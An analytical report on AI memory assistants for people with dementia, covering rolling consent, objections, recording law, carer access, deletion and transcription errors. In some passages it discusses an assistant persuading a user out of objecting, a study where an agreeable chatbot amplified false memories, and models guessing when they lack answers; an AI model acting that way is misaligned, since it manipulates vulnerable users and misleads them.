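Berridge and colleagues built a web application called Let's Talk Tech for this kind of planning. A person with mild Alzheimer's disease and a care partner work through it at home without a professional. It covers location tracking, sensors in the home, web cameras and artificial companion robots. For each technology, the pair read about what it does and its main risks and benefits, then discuss it. The person with dementia records whether she would accept it, accept it on certain conditions or refuse it. The pair also see alternatives, so that refusing is a real choice. They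 finish with a summary that they can edit later.

The researchers invited 110 people. Thirty-three enrolled with a partner, and 29 pairs, all but one of them married couples, completed all four parts. About half found some of it uncomfortable, since it can make people worry about becoming a burden, but all of them said it was worth it. Of the 24 people with dementia who answered the question, three thought the tool leaned towards using technology and none thought it leaned against.

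Berridge, Turner and Liu (2022), in *Pilot Study of a Self-Administered Advance Planning Tool for Technology Use*, compared participants' answers before and after using the tool. Both groups said they understood the technologies better afterward, and care partners felt more prepared to make decisions about them. Care partners gained more on several measures. Berridge (2024), in *Let's Talk Tech*, adds that care partners knew more about what the other person wanted.

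These results are promising, but the pilot had no comparison group, and much of the improvement was in how well people thought they understood. Nearly all the participants were white, and all came from research registries. A controlled trial listed by TrialX is to enrol 120 pairs and follow them for three months, which is too short to show what matters for Joan: whether people still want what they chose earlier once their disease has advanced.

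A small version of her problem appeared in the pilot. An average of four days after using the tool, four to six of the 29 people with dementia, depending on the question, could not remember it well enough to answer. Their written choices may have been sound, but they could no longer explain how they had reached them.

A German trial is testing more intensive help, though for medical care rather than technology. In *Project DECIDE II*, Athanasiadi, Thyrian and colleagues (2025) plan to recruit 150 people with mild to moderate dementia or a mild cognitive disorder between March 2025 and January 2027. Everyone gets home visits from a specialist nurse. Those in the treatment group are also offered two appointments about planning ahead. In the first, they talk about their values and experiences of living and dying. In the second, they decide whether they want a document and, if so, which kind.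 The nurse assesses capacity before anyone makes an advance directive, and helps draft it.

After six months, the researchers will compare how many people in each group have planning documents, whether their directives were based on informed consent, and how burdened their relatives feel. There are no results yet. The team expects more people to drop out of the group offered extra help, as happened in earlier work, so it assigns two people to that group for every one in the other. A good result would support talking about values before filling in forms, but it wouldn't show that a directive should prevail over someone who later objects to it.

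### Checking again, and knowing when to stop

Even an excellent directive can't replace asking Joan. *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* criticises the habit of treating consent as a one-off authorisation. The usual alternative is process consent, or rolling consent. *How to deal with the consent of adults with cognitive impairment* describes its three parts. Researchers repeat the information without waiting to be asked, and seek consent or assent again at each stage. They listen to what the person says, and how she says it, for signs that she is taking part willingly. They keep telling her that she can stop.

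*Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia* (Bigwood, Staples and Sharp, 2026) describes work with four care-home residents aged 80 to 96 to find out which activities they liked. At every session, the researchers introduced themselves again, explained what they were doing and what they would record, and waited for a yes or a nod. Before starting, they asked relatives or staff how each resident showed distress, because people show it differently. They would have ended the session at any of those signs, but none appeared. The consent form also let residents say whether they wanted to continue if they became less able to consent.

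A person can still seem to agree when they are only being polite or enjoying the company. Dorothy, who was 96, chose a drawing pad and pens but hadn't used them by the next visit, and she kept offering the researchers tea. They suspected she was being a good hostess, so they changed their introduction to say that they weren't selling anything and that she wouldn't offend anyone by disliking an item. Anna, also 96, mostly ignored the items and talked to the researchers. Joan might likewise chat happily with her assistant because she enjoys the company, which would not mean she assents to the recording.

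Asking too often also causes problems. Bigwood and colleagues cite an earlier study in which repeated questions confused people, who wondered why they had to answer them again. Research sessions provide a natural time to ask, but a microphone that runs all day doesn't, so somebody has to choose when. Once a month is a reasonable start, with an extra check after a major software update, a hospital stay or repeated objections.

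Studies differ on what should happen when a participant shows dissent. In *An integrated intervention of computerized cognitive training and physical exercise*, a study protocol, dissent ends the session and automatically withdraws consent. *Maintenance Cognitive Stimulation Therapy (CST) for dementia* is less strict: researchers can stop an assessment if someone shows discomfort, but once a person loses capacity, their earlier consent can still indicate what they would prefer.

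The strict rule would end Joan's recording the first time she swore at the light. That would do little harm to a study, but Joan might lose answers she wants. The looser rule could let a decision from January outweigh months of complaints. A compromise would be to stop recording for the rest of the day whenever she objects, and to leave it off after a third objection in a month until someone has talked to her properly. Three is arbitrary, but if Joan agrees to it in January, Ruth can't decide in November that the last five objections didn't count.

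Joan's stopping signs should include more than words. She might put a tea towel over the device, unplug it or take her phone calls in the garden. Ruth and Margaret could add other signs they know, such as Joan going quiet when she is really upset.

Counting Joan's objections can be a misleading way to measure how much she minds being recorded, though. She objects whenever she notices the recording, so the count depends partly on how visible the light is. If the company dimmed the light, she would complain less even if she minded just as much. At each check, the person asking should show her the device, tell her it is recording and see how she reacts.

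### What the Supreme Court's ruling adds

Judges in England have been deciding how much weight to give the objections of people without capacity. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* (2026) reports that seven justices ruled on 2 June 2026 that people without capacity can consent to confinement through their wishes and feelings. The press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) adds that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt about what the person feels.

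According to Kelly and colleagues, the court also accepted that someone in a secure care home can consent tacitly if she understands her situation and has a realistic opportunity to object but doesn't. Her compliance is weaker evidence of consent if she is taking sedatives that could keep her from objecting. In *The Discipline of Reasons*, Wells (2026) argues that the court's reliance on apparent contentment weakened one of England's oldest protections against unlawful detention.

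Lower courts have since heard cases in which the person does object. *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) reports on BW, an autistic young woman with her own flat and key. Everyone except BW agreed that her care was in her best interests, and the local authority argued that she was not deprived of her liberty. The judge did not accept that the case was marginal, because BW was objecting "as loudly and frequently as her condition enables her to do".

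Joan's objections are less constant. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) describes a judgment that places recent cases on a spectrum and counts "occasional and changeable" objection among the borderline ones. The woman in that case, TW, objected repeatedly to her care home, but mainly to outsiders rather than to the staff she saw every day. Joan might likewise complain to Margaret and be polite to Ruth, so whoever reviews the recording should ask them both. These judgments are only examples, since most depend on their own facts and don't bind other courts, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post-AGNI case tracker* (2026) notes.

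The ruling is about confinement, so Joan's silence on her calmer days is still not valid consent to recording. The court expressly distinguished consent to confinement from the waiver of a right, which must be free and fully informed. In paragraphs reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, the court does list electronic monitoring among the measures that people could misuse even in someone's own home.

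The judgment is more useful as a guide to how to treat Joan. The court took an objection seriously even from someone who couldn't have passed a capacity test, and it gave weight to silence only where the person had a real chance to object. Joan has no such chance while she doesn't know the device is on.

### When the assistant reminds Joan that she agreed

In November, Joan notices the light and says that she never agreed to this. The assistant replies that she agreed in January because it helps her remember things. She says, "Oh, did I?" and puts the kettle on.

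The reply is true, and it would be wrong to keep the fact from her. But she can't check it, and it comes from a product whose maker may lose a subscription if she switches the recording off. The company also holds the record showing that she agreed. Even if nobody at the company means to manipulate her, developers who test different replies and keep whichever leaves users calmest could easily end up with one that talks her out of objecting.

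Joan's memory loss makes this worse. Someone who remembered would get crosser each time and eventually ring the company or throw the device away. Joan starts afresh each time, so even forty objections have no cumulative effect unless someone else counts them. The assistant should log each objection, and a supporter should see the count.

Neutral wording is the easiest remedy. The assistant could tell Joan that it is recording, that she agreed to this in January, that she has asked it to stop four times this month, and that it can stop now. Joan and the psychologist should agree on the wording in January, and the software should use it exactly instead of composing a new reply each time. This keeps the software from trying to persuade her to continue, but Joan still has to trust the company's account of what happened, and she may be too polite to object.

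Joan would probably find a recording of her own voice more convincing. In January the psychologist could record her explaining why she wants the microphone, and Margaret could keep a copy so that nobody can alter the recording unnoticed. But hearing herself sound so sure could stop Joan from raising an objection she has every right to make, and could upset her if she notices how much she has changed. The recording should include her doubts as well as her reasons, and it should play only if she asks why she agreed.

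Unlike either of these, a person can notice when Joan is saying yes to be nice. That person should not be Ruth or Margaret, who each have a stake in the answer. Lyreskog says carers often report making decisions for the other person as if for themselves, while knowing that the values behind those decisions are not their own. The psychologist or an independent advocate would be better.

But independent checks are expensive. Souresh and Cairns (2026), in *A new era for detention in care*, report that referrals under England's main scheme for authorising confinement rose from 13,700 in the year before the court's 2014 decision to 332,455 in 2023/24. No health service will send a psychologist to every home with an AI assistant, so visits will have to go first to people who object.

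If consent to home recording expires every three months, the company and the family have to arrange a conversation to renew it, so ending the recording doesn't depend on Joan remembering to do so. But renewal could become a box that Ruth ticks on her phone, and Joan could lose answers overnight because the psychologist was on holiday when renewal was due. So only consent to new recording should expire, while the reminders and the existing record stay available, and her supporter should get a warning a fortnight before. Once Joan can no longer consent, she can't renew either, and someone has to make the decision openly under local law.

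The best everyday protection is an off switch that Joan can use without remembering anything. It lets her stop the recording whenever she wants, without having to persuade anyone first. It should be a large physical switch next to the light, labelled "recording", and it should work at once, with no password, menu or request for confirmation. Experts whom Berridge and colleagues consulted also suggested letting people pause a device when they want privacy.

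It also has drawbacks. Joan may knock it while dusting, or turn it off in a temper and wonder the next day why the assistant has no record of the plumber. The assistant should then tell her that the recording was off, instead of guessing. It shouldn't turn the recording back on overnight unless someone has asked her first, because that would quietly overrule her.

No trial has compared these remedies. The switch and the expiry date should come first because neither requires persuading Joan of anything. Fixed wording is very easy to add. The playback is the most doubtful of the five and should never be the only answer she gets.

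When Joan objects for the third time in November, the recording stops and the psychologist returns. On three different mornings, Joan says that people should be able to talk in their own kitchen, but she is also glad each time to have her doctor's appointments recorded. The kitchen microphone stays off, and the appointment recordings and pill reminders continue. Joan can no longer ask the assistant what the plumber said, and Ruth gets more phone calls.

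## Recording other people and sharing the record with carers

Joan's kitchen microphone is off, but the assistant still records her medical appointments, including what the doctor says. Joan can consent only for herself. Ruth would like to read the record. Doing so would help her look after Joan, but she would also learn things that Joan has chosen not to mention.

### What other people can expect

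The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone gave it, helps with both problems. So whether a recording is acceptable depends on who was speaking, about whom, to whom and on what understanding.

Joan's doctor tells her to halve a tablet because he wants her to do it, so a recording that reminds her serves the purpose of the appointment. It would be different if the recording reached the doctor's employer, who wanted to know how long he spends with each patient. Margaret talks to Joan as a friend, and may say more about her son's debts because she knows Joan will forget. If the assistant leads Joan to mention the debts at lunch with Ruth, Margaret loses privacy she was relying on.

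Ireri (2025) similarly argues in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* that people disclose different things in different relationships, and that a chatbot that remembers all of it blurs the boundaries between them. Ireri prefers designs that keep one project's conversations separate from others. Joan's assistant could likewise store appointments separately from visits, so that it never mentions Margaret's son when someone asks about tablets.

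Norms are not always a good guide, though. People haven't settled on any for microphones in kitchens, and some existing norms are bad. Many families assume that someone with dementia has no secrets from her relatives, but that wouldn't make it right for Ruth to read everything. Software may also misjudge what is appropriate. Jawaid and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which language models reasoned poorly about such norms. Today's models may well do better, but a fixed rule never to record Margaret is still safer than relying on their judgment. The REMORA prototype checks for other people's private words only before it offers an unprompted cue. If Joan asked it in front of Ruth what Margaret had said, that check would not stop it from answering aloud.

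### Whether people know about the recording

Margaret can't object to a recording she doesn't know about, and a small light is a poor way to tell her. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports a study by the German campaign group HateAid in which 61% of adults did not recognise the light on Meta's smart glasses as a recording signal. In EPIC's *AI wearables want to remember everything*, a lawyer at the American privacy group also complains that the light is small and that not everyone knows what it means.

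Takhshid (2024) proposes that the law require "privacy frictions", noticeable features that alert a reasonable bystander even if they make the device less convenient. For Joan, a spoken announcement at the start of each recording would work well, because she may forget to tell people herself. The announcement should also explain how to stop the recording, so that a visitor can refuse without leaving.

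A paid carer is in a weaker position than a visitor because she works in Joan's home. Before she takes the job, she should know what the assistant records, who can hear it and whether anyone will use it to check her hours. She should also be able to pause it for a private phone call. Relatives sometimes have good reason to want a recording, because a person with dementia may be unable to report a carer who steals from them. But recording with the carer's knowledge can also deter theft, and it is fair to honest carers.

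### One-party and all-party consent

American law on recording varies by state. According to the US Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, federal law lets a private person record a conversation if one party consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Joan is a party to her own appointment, so she doesn't need the doctor's permission under federal law.

Joan's consent doesn't extend to conversations she isn't part of. If she goes to answer the door while Ruth and a paid carer keep talking, neither of them may have agreed to be recorded. The department thinks consent can be implied when a recording protects a person or institution, captures no more than necessary, and someone in the conversation has been told about it. A microphone that runs all day would probably capture more than necessary. The rule also seems to depend on the consenting person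 being able to consent, and by November Joan could no longer consent to the kitchen microphone.

Other states require everyone's agreement. The California Penal Code's *Section 632* (2024) makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without the consent of all parties, whether they are on the phone or in the same room. According to a guide from RCFP, an American press-freedom group, the law excludes conversations in public places. In California, Joan could therefore record a chat at a bus stop, but she would need consent to record her doctor in the consulting room or Margaret in the kitchen.

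### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both recording personal information and what happens to it afterwards. It doesn't apply to what individuals do for purely personal or household reasons. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, gives the example in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) of someone who shares a video only with a relative or friend. So Joan is probably exempt if she records an appointment and plays it to Ruth.

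Regulators and courts interpret this exemption narrowly. In *C 212/13*, the EU's top court (CJEU) held that a security camera on a family home fell outside it because the camera also filmed a public space. Krempl (2026) reports in *Smart Glasses and the GDPR* that Hamburg's data protection officer believes people lose the exemption if they film uninvolved strangers with smart glasses or let Meta train AI on the footage. Wearing camera glasses on a walk through town is therefore a bigger legal risk for Joan than recording with a phone on the doctor's desk. A care agency that used her record to manage its staff would not be exempt.

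The household exemption covers Joan but not the company behind the assistant. The EDPB considers that makers and AI providers must still comply with the GDPR for the processing they control, and should not rely on users to inform other people for them. A line in Joan's contract telling her to warn visitors would not be enough.

Health data has extra protection under Article 9 of the GDPR, which prohibits companies from processing it unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent from the person concerned. Joan can give that consent for her own diagnosis, but if Margaret mentions her cancer treatment, Joan can't consent for her, and the company would need another exception. It would be simpler not to keep the remark.

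The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) recommend filtering out other people's voices wherever possible. That makes sense for a device that only takes commands, but it would remove the doctor's advice from Joan's record. A reasonable adaptation would keep other people's words only when they are speaking to Joan and she will need to act on what they say.

Doctors can also object to being recorded. The EDPB lists medical facilities among the places where recording is especially sensitive and where national law or local rules may prohibit it. According to Soares, the Dutch regulator has urged venue owners to ban AI camera glasses, a ban that could exclude disabled people who depend on them. When Joan books an appointment, she should ask whether she can record it. If the doctor refuses, a written summary would give her most of the benefit.

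The rules may also change. Soares reports that EU governments support amendments that would make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data, and have dropped a proposed unconditional right to object. If the amendments become law in this form, Margaret might have to justify objecting to a company training on her voice. A company that makes memory assistants could avoid the problem by promising never to train on other people's speech.

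### What surveys show about privacy

People can want to use a recording device and still dislike being recorded by one. Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, reports that 43% of people aged 16 and over had used smart glasses or would like to, but 76% didn't want others to record them with smart glasses.

Jawaid and colleagues asked 50 people about a memory assistant. Forty-six (92%) were at least slightly concerned about privacy, but 32 (64%) answered "yes" or "maybe" when asked if they would be comfortable with a device or app listening to their conversations, with consent. Participants' written comments were more about data security and unauthorised access than about wrong answers. Jawaid and colleagues conclude that privacy, rather than accuracy, is the main obstacle to adoption, and that people will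 accept recording if they control the record.

The survey is weak evidence for both conclusions. It asked people to rate their concern about privacy but not about accuracy, and only later invited them to name other worries. Answering "maybe" also doesn't amount to acceptance. With 50 respondents, the 95% confidence interval around 64% runs from about 51% to 77%, even if the sample was representative. It probably wasn't, because the respondents came from one city and largely from one institution's network, and 44% expected the assistant to be most useful in discussions with teachers or mentors. As the researchers acknowledge, the survey measured what people said they would do, and they had not tested their privacy features with bystanders.

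### What users and relatives want

For *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, Löbe and Petersen (2025) interviewed 12 people with dementia, most in the early stage, and 15 family carers in Germany. They used short comic strips to present three imagined devices: a GPS bracelet, a camera that warns carers when someone is becoming upset, and a dressing aid.

Both groups thought technology could empower people with dementia, for example by letting them go for a walk alone. One carer thought a man would take advice from a smart clothes hanger more readily than from the person looking after him. But both groups feared surveillance and patronising treatment, especially from the camera, even though it would not transmit pictures or sound.

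People with dementia and carers differed most over safety and privacy. People with dementia generally rated privacy highly, and some would have accepted more danger to keep it, while some carers would have restricted it to keep the person safe. One man with dementia expected a relative who tracked him to reproach him for going where he shouldn't. Joan might similarly worry about what Ruth would say after reading what Joan told the doctor.

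However, some people with dementia preferred human help to greater independence, and some carers worried that the technology would monitor them too. Most participants were imagining the devices rather than describing experience with them, and none of the three devices was a memory assistant. A device that stores conversations would probably worry participants more than a bracelet that shows only where someone went.

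Salai, Kirton and colleagues (2022), in *Views and experiences on the use of voice assistants*, studied products such as Amazon's Alexa in use, though mostly from the carers' point of view. They drew on interviews with two family carers and eight professionals, discussions in a group of 24 that included only two people with dementia, and a one-week test in one home.

Carers valued the reassurance. One woman's family used to ring her every day about her tablets. She would say she had taken them, but they would arrive to find she hadn't. With a video device in her home, they could watch remotely as she took them. Another woman kept unplugging her Alexa, apparently because she thought it was a fire risk, and her family put up notes telling her not to. Salai and colleagues point out that she may have been trying to stop using it.

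In the home test, a son had already installed cameras to check when his mother's paid carers visited. She had been using a food storage area as a toilet, so the researchers added a recording of a familiar voice that told her where the toilet was whenever she entered that area. The son reported no accidents that week and was glad to spend less of their time together cleaning. The recording may well have spared her some embarrassment too, but she had advanced dementia, so the evidence comes from him.

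The relatives in these studies mostly wanted to know that the person was safe, while the people with dementia also cared about how much their relatives knew. A tool that shares less information can sometimes satisfy both. The family who watched the woman take her tablets might have learned almost as much from an alert sent when she hadn't opened her pillbox.

### Five levels of access

Joan has to decide how much of her record Ruth can see. Each option protects something and can also go wrong.

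| Ruth's access | What it protects | What it enables | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Joan's privacy and her visitors' | Joan can speak freely | Nobody notices if a visitor is cheating her |
| Summaries | Exact words and most small talk | Ruth can prepare for appointments | A summary may reveal a secret or omit a warning |
| Alerts only | Everything except the chosen events | Ruth learns about a missed pill | Ruth uses the alerts to nag or restrict Joan |
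| Full record | Almost nothing from Ruth | Ruth can check answers and spot fraud | A relative finds bank details, plans and complaints |
| After a trigger | Joan's privacy until then | Ruth can help once Joan can't manage | A relative declares the trigger too early |

Financial abuse is a reason both for and against giving relatives access to the record. If Ruth can see in Joan's record that a roofer has called three times and asked for cash each time, she could stop him. But a dishonest relative could use the same record to learn where Joan keeps her bank card and when she will be out. He could also find out that she has complained about him to Margaret, and start discouraging Margaret's visits. Even an honest relative can become controlling if she questions Joan about every conversation.

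Giving carers access after a trigger seems a good compromise, but it requires someone to decide when the trigger has occurred. "When Joan loses capacity" is too vague, because a person can have capacity for some decisions and not others, and the doctors in the Ontario case disagreed about one woman's capacity. A better trigger would be a specific event, such as a hospital admission, confirmed by someone who gains nothing from the access. Carers should see only the relevant part of the record, and their access should end after a set time.

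The assistant should share nothing from Joan's record until she chooses what to share. She might let Ruth know about missed pills but keep her appointments private, because Ruth argues with the doctor. The assistant should also send few alerts. One professional in Salai and colleagues' study described a woman whose sensors set off more than a hundred alarms in a month. The assistant should log each time someone looks at Joan's record and show the log to her and to a second person she trusts, since she may forget what it says.

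### When a daughter asks about her father's will

Frank is a hypothetical 81-year-old widower with dementia. His daughter Claire does his shopping and knows his password. One evening she asks his memory assistant what he has said about his will.

The record contains three relevant conversations. In March, Frank told his solicitor that he wanted to divide the house equally between Claire and her brother Daniel. In June, he told Daniel that the house would be his. In August, he told a neighbour that he might leave everything to a lifeboat charity. A system that favours recent items might report only the August remark, and Claire couldn't tell whether he was joking. None of these remarks is his will, so even an accurate report of them could mislead her.

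Claire is also the wrong person to give the answer to, because Frank spoke to his solicitor in confidence and she has money at stake. If she finds out what he told Daniel, she may press Frank to change his mind. But she may also have good reason to fear that Daniel is already pressing him. The assistant can't reliably tell which is the case.

Ideally, Frank would have decided in advance that only he could ask about wills and legal advice. The assistant should then tell Claire that it doesn't share information on those subjects and that she can ask her father. It should give this reply whether or not the record contains anything about them, because if it refused only when there was something to hide, Claire could infer that there was something. It should also show her question to Frank and to someone he trusts who won't inherit. If Claire is worried about Daniel, she can contact the solicitor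 or the local adult safeguarding service, who can talk to Frank alone.

None of this works if the assistant mistakes Claire for Frank. Jawaid and colleagues' prototype ties each record to a single account, so anyone with the password can ask about anything in it. Claire needs her own account with its own permissions. The EDPB recommends access controls for voice assistants, but notes that passwords are unsuitable if people must say them aloud. Voice recognition is an alternative, though it requires storing biometric data. If Frank asks about his will while Claire is in the room, the assistant should offer to show him the answer on his screen.

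It may be safest not to record the solicitor's visit at all. The solicitor could instead send Frank a letter about what they discussed, which he can keep somewhere private.

### What deletion has to remove

Suppose Joan's phone is still recording after an appointment when Margaret drops in and talks about her son's debts. Margaret notices and asks Joan to delete the recording, and Joan does. By then the assistant may have transcribed the conversation, summarised it and linked the summary to Margaret's name. It may also have stored an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the summary's meaning and helps a search find it. Unless these are deleted too, Joan could ask the assistant about Margaret next week and hear about the debts.

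An early version of Jawaid and colleagues' prototype used three separate databases for records, embeddings and relationships. If a deletion failed in one of them, the assistant could still find the deleted memory. They moved everything into a single database, where one operation removes a record along with its embedding, tags, links and any citations to it in earlier answers.

This is a good design, but that list doesn't include the original audio, the full transcript or the text of earlier answers, any of which could contain the secret. The prototype also uses outside companies' speech and language models, and the researchers have not checked whether copies remain in those companies' logs. Complete deletion would also have to cover backups, summaries already sent to Ruth, and general conclusions such as "Margaret has money worries". If a company has trained a model on the conversation, deleting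 the recording won't undo that. Soares quotes an activist who says it is very hard even to prove that a company used someone's data for training.

The company should test deletion by asking the assistant about the removed conversation by name, subject and date. The assistant should find nothing each time. If some copies will remain in backups for a month, the company should tell Margaret.

Margaret also needs a way to request deletion without going through Joan, who may forget the request before she acts on it. Tech Policy Press' *Who Really Controls Your Digital Likeness in the Age of AI Wearables* criticises makers of AI wearables for offering to delete information about children under 13 but not about other people recorded without their consent. The right to deletion needs limits. Margaret should be able to remove what she said about her son, but a doctor shouldn't be able to erase bad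 advice that Joan is still following.

Many recordings should be deleted automatically. In its voice-assistant guidelines, the EDPB objects to keeping data until the user asks for its deletion, and Joan is unlikely to remember to ask. Her assistant could delete the recording of the plumber's visit once the boiler has worked for a month, but keep the doctor's instruction about her tablets until the doctor changes it.

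## Answering when the record, the user and the carer disagree

The doctor's instruction about Joan's tablets may stay in the record for months, along with any mistake in it. Suppose the doctor said "halve the white tablet from Monday" and the software transcribed it as "have the white tablet from Monday". Joan's page has an instruction to ring the surgery before changing her tablets, but she won't ring because she doesn't know her dose has changed.

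Most people can catch some of an AI system's errors. They can look up a capital city, for example, or remember what they ate yesterday. Jawaid and colleagues point out that users like Joan have neither check, so she may act on a false answer about her past as if it were true.

*Hallucinating with AI* (2025), a philosophy paper, takes this further with a variation on a well-known thought experiment about Otto, a man with memory loss who relies on a notebook. In the paper's version, Otto relies on a chatbot instead, and it shows him a picture of himself at a nonexistent museum. According to the paper, the chatbot has changed his memory, because it was part of how he remembered. Whether or not that is right, somebody has to correct the record, because if Joan is only told once that the assistant was wrong, she will forget the correction, ask again and get the old answer.

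Joan might prevent some of these mistakes by checking and endorsing the important parts of her record early. In the original thought experiment, Otto's notebook is supposed to count as part of his memory partly because he endorsed its contents in the past, a condition listed in *What Role(s) Will GenAI Play in Human Memory?* (Wilson, Goodge and colleagues, 2026). The REMORA prototype produces a summary when a recording ends. If Joan played it before leaving the surgery, the doctor could notice that the instruction to halve the tablet was missing. A later check would not be as good, because the doctor would no longer be there to correct the summary.

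### From a spoken sentence to an answer

REMORA's rule is to answer only from stored evidence, which engineers call grounding. The system keeps the transcript beside each summary so that it can show Joan what an answer is based on. If it fails to process a recording, it displays the failure, because Joan might otherwise believe that it had captured an appointment when it hadn't.

The search combines several rankings because each one fails on some kinds of question. If Joan asks what her new tablet is called, searching by meaning handles an unusual drug name poorly, while matching exact words works well. Searching by meaning works better if she asks about her "tablets" and the record contains only "medicine". The question "What did she say yesterday?" has almost no topic, so the system has to rely on the speaker and the date.

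Once the language model has written an answer from the highest-ranked items, a second step shortens it to make it easy to take in. Jawaid and colleagues argue that shortening can't add anything the evidence doesn't support, but it could still remove something that matters. For example, "Halve the white tablet if you feel dizzy" might become "halve the white tablet", which loses the condition even though every word is in the record.

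The running prototype is weaker than the written design in two ways. In the design, the system refuses to answer if even the best match scores below a threshold. The prototype has no threshold, so the language model alone judges whether the items answer the question. A threshold on the combined score would be crude anyway, because the top item in a ranking earns 1/61 of a point whether it fits the question perfectly or barely. A threshold on the underlying similarity measures would be better. The prototype's provenance link also leads to the whole conversation instead of the relevant sentence, so Joan might have to search a twenty-minute appointment for one line about a tablet.

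Jawaid and colleagues have built a test for grounding and abstention but have not yet measured either. It has 250 questions about 25 conversations. Seventy of the questions have no answer in the conversation, which is good because a test with only answerable questions would reward a system that never refuses. The test will count answers given without evidence separately from refusals when the evidence was there.

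Their pilot had only ten users, all of whom said they had memory difficulties. They recorded short scripted conversations and asked about them soon afterwards, and each session included a question about something the system had never recorded. The system usually found relevant memories when asked direct questions, but the researchers give no success rate for answers or refusals. The pilot shows that people can use such a system after a short introduction, but it doesn't show that Joan can trust what the system tells her.

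### Mistakes that grounding can't catch

The researchers measured transcription by word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. The rate was 5.7% on clear recordings of people reading aloud and 12.3% on recordings that were harder to follow. Wrong words made up 11.3 of those 12.3 percentage points, and missing words only 0.4. Adding background noise to the clear recordings raised the rate to as much as 10.6%, again almost entirely through wrong words.

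At an error rate of 12.3%, the transcript of a 500-word conversation would contain about 60 errors, most of them probably harmless. A real appointment may be harder to transcribe than someone reading aloud, since people mumble and interrupt each other. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers transcribed less than half of the planned recordings and didn't choose them at random. The finding that errors are mostly wrong words is more reliable.

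A missing word would be safer than an error that still leaves a complete sentence. If the transcript read "the white tablet from Monday", Joan might wonder what she was supposed to do with the tablet. But "Have the white tablet from Monday" makes sense, so the system stores it as evidence. When Joan asks, the answer is wrong even though it matches the record, cites the right appointment and passes every test of grounding.

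Jawaid and colleagues recognise this problem and see provenance as the only available defence, because a user who has doubts can read the source. But checking the transcript can reveal a bad summary, not a misheard word, so the audio of any instruction about medicine is worth keeping until somebody has confirmed the instruction.

Software can't reliably detect plausible mistakes in its own memory either. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers corrupted the material an AI agent used to build its memory. The agent recognised random text well. In one run it wrote 112 notes marking content as corrupted, and none of the inserted text from *Moby-Dick* ended up in its memory. Plausible wrong details did more harm, because they entered the memory as facts and the agent later used them in its answers.

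### How often models guess

When the record doesn't contain the answer, REMORA depends on its language model to refuse. Models vary widely in how readily they do this. One benchmark asks factual questions on many subjects and measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 as the model that guessed least, at 17%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported a fall within one company, from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

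These percentages measure how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't have the answer, not how often it is wrong overall. A model that answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the other ten has a guessing rate of 60%. If it answered only 40 correctly and guessed wrongly on six of the other 60, it would still give six wrong answers, but its guessing rate would be 10%. The guessing rate matters most when Joan asks about something the assistant never recorded, because then no model can have the answer.

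The benchmark tests general knowledge, though, and a model may behave differently when it is given Joan's record and instructions to refuse. The figures therefore can't show which model would make the best memory assistant, but they are a good reason for a company to repeat its own refusal tests every time it changes the model.

### When a wrong answer becomes a false memory

Joan might also come to remember a wrong answer as something that happened to her. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One of these mentioned the robbers' car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. The first group answered on a form, the second answered a chatbot that only asked the questions, and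 the third answered a chatbot that the researchers had told to agree with people and elaborate on what they said.

The agreeable chatbot produced false memories on 36.4% of the misleading items, compared with 26.8% for the plain chatbot, 21.6% for the form and 10.8% for people who saw no misleading questions. A week later the rate for the agreeable chatbot was almost the same, at 36.8%, but the rate for people who had seen no misleading questions had risen to 20.4%, narrowing the gap from about 26 percentage points to 16.

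Pictures can have a similar effect. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024, *Synthetic Human Memories*) showed 200 people a set of images, then either the same images again or versions altered with AI. People who saw AI-generated videos of altered images reported about twice as many false memories as people who saw the originals again, and were more confident in them. Many phones now edit photographs automatically, for instance by removing people from the background, so a memory assistant with a camera should keep the unedited picture.

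A later experiment suggests that conversation is riskier than text. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) asked 180 people to read an article. Those who then discussed it with a misleading chatbot formed more false memories than those who read a misleading summary. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* notes that the study tested only immediate recall of material with no particular personal relevance. The researchers introduced the errors deliberately in all of these experiments, so the results can't show how often an honest assistant would cause false memories.

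It is also unclear whether people with dementia are more suggestible. *A meta-analysis of false memory in healthy and pathological cognitive aging* (Huan, Otgaar and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 150 articles. Older adults formed more false memories than younger ones. People with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease formed more spontaneous false memories than healthy older adults, by about half a standard deviation. For false memories suggested by other people, the estimated difference was 0.61 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.29 to 1.50, which is consistent with no difference or a large one.

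Joan may soon forget a wrong answer, which offers some protection. But the error stays in the record, so the assistant may repeat it to her many times.

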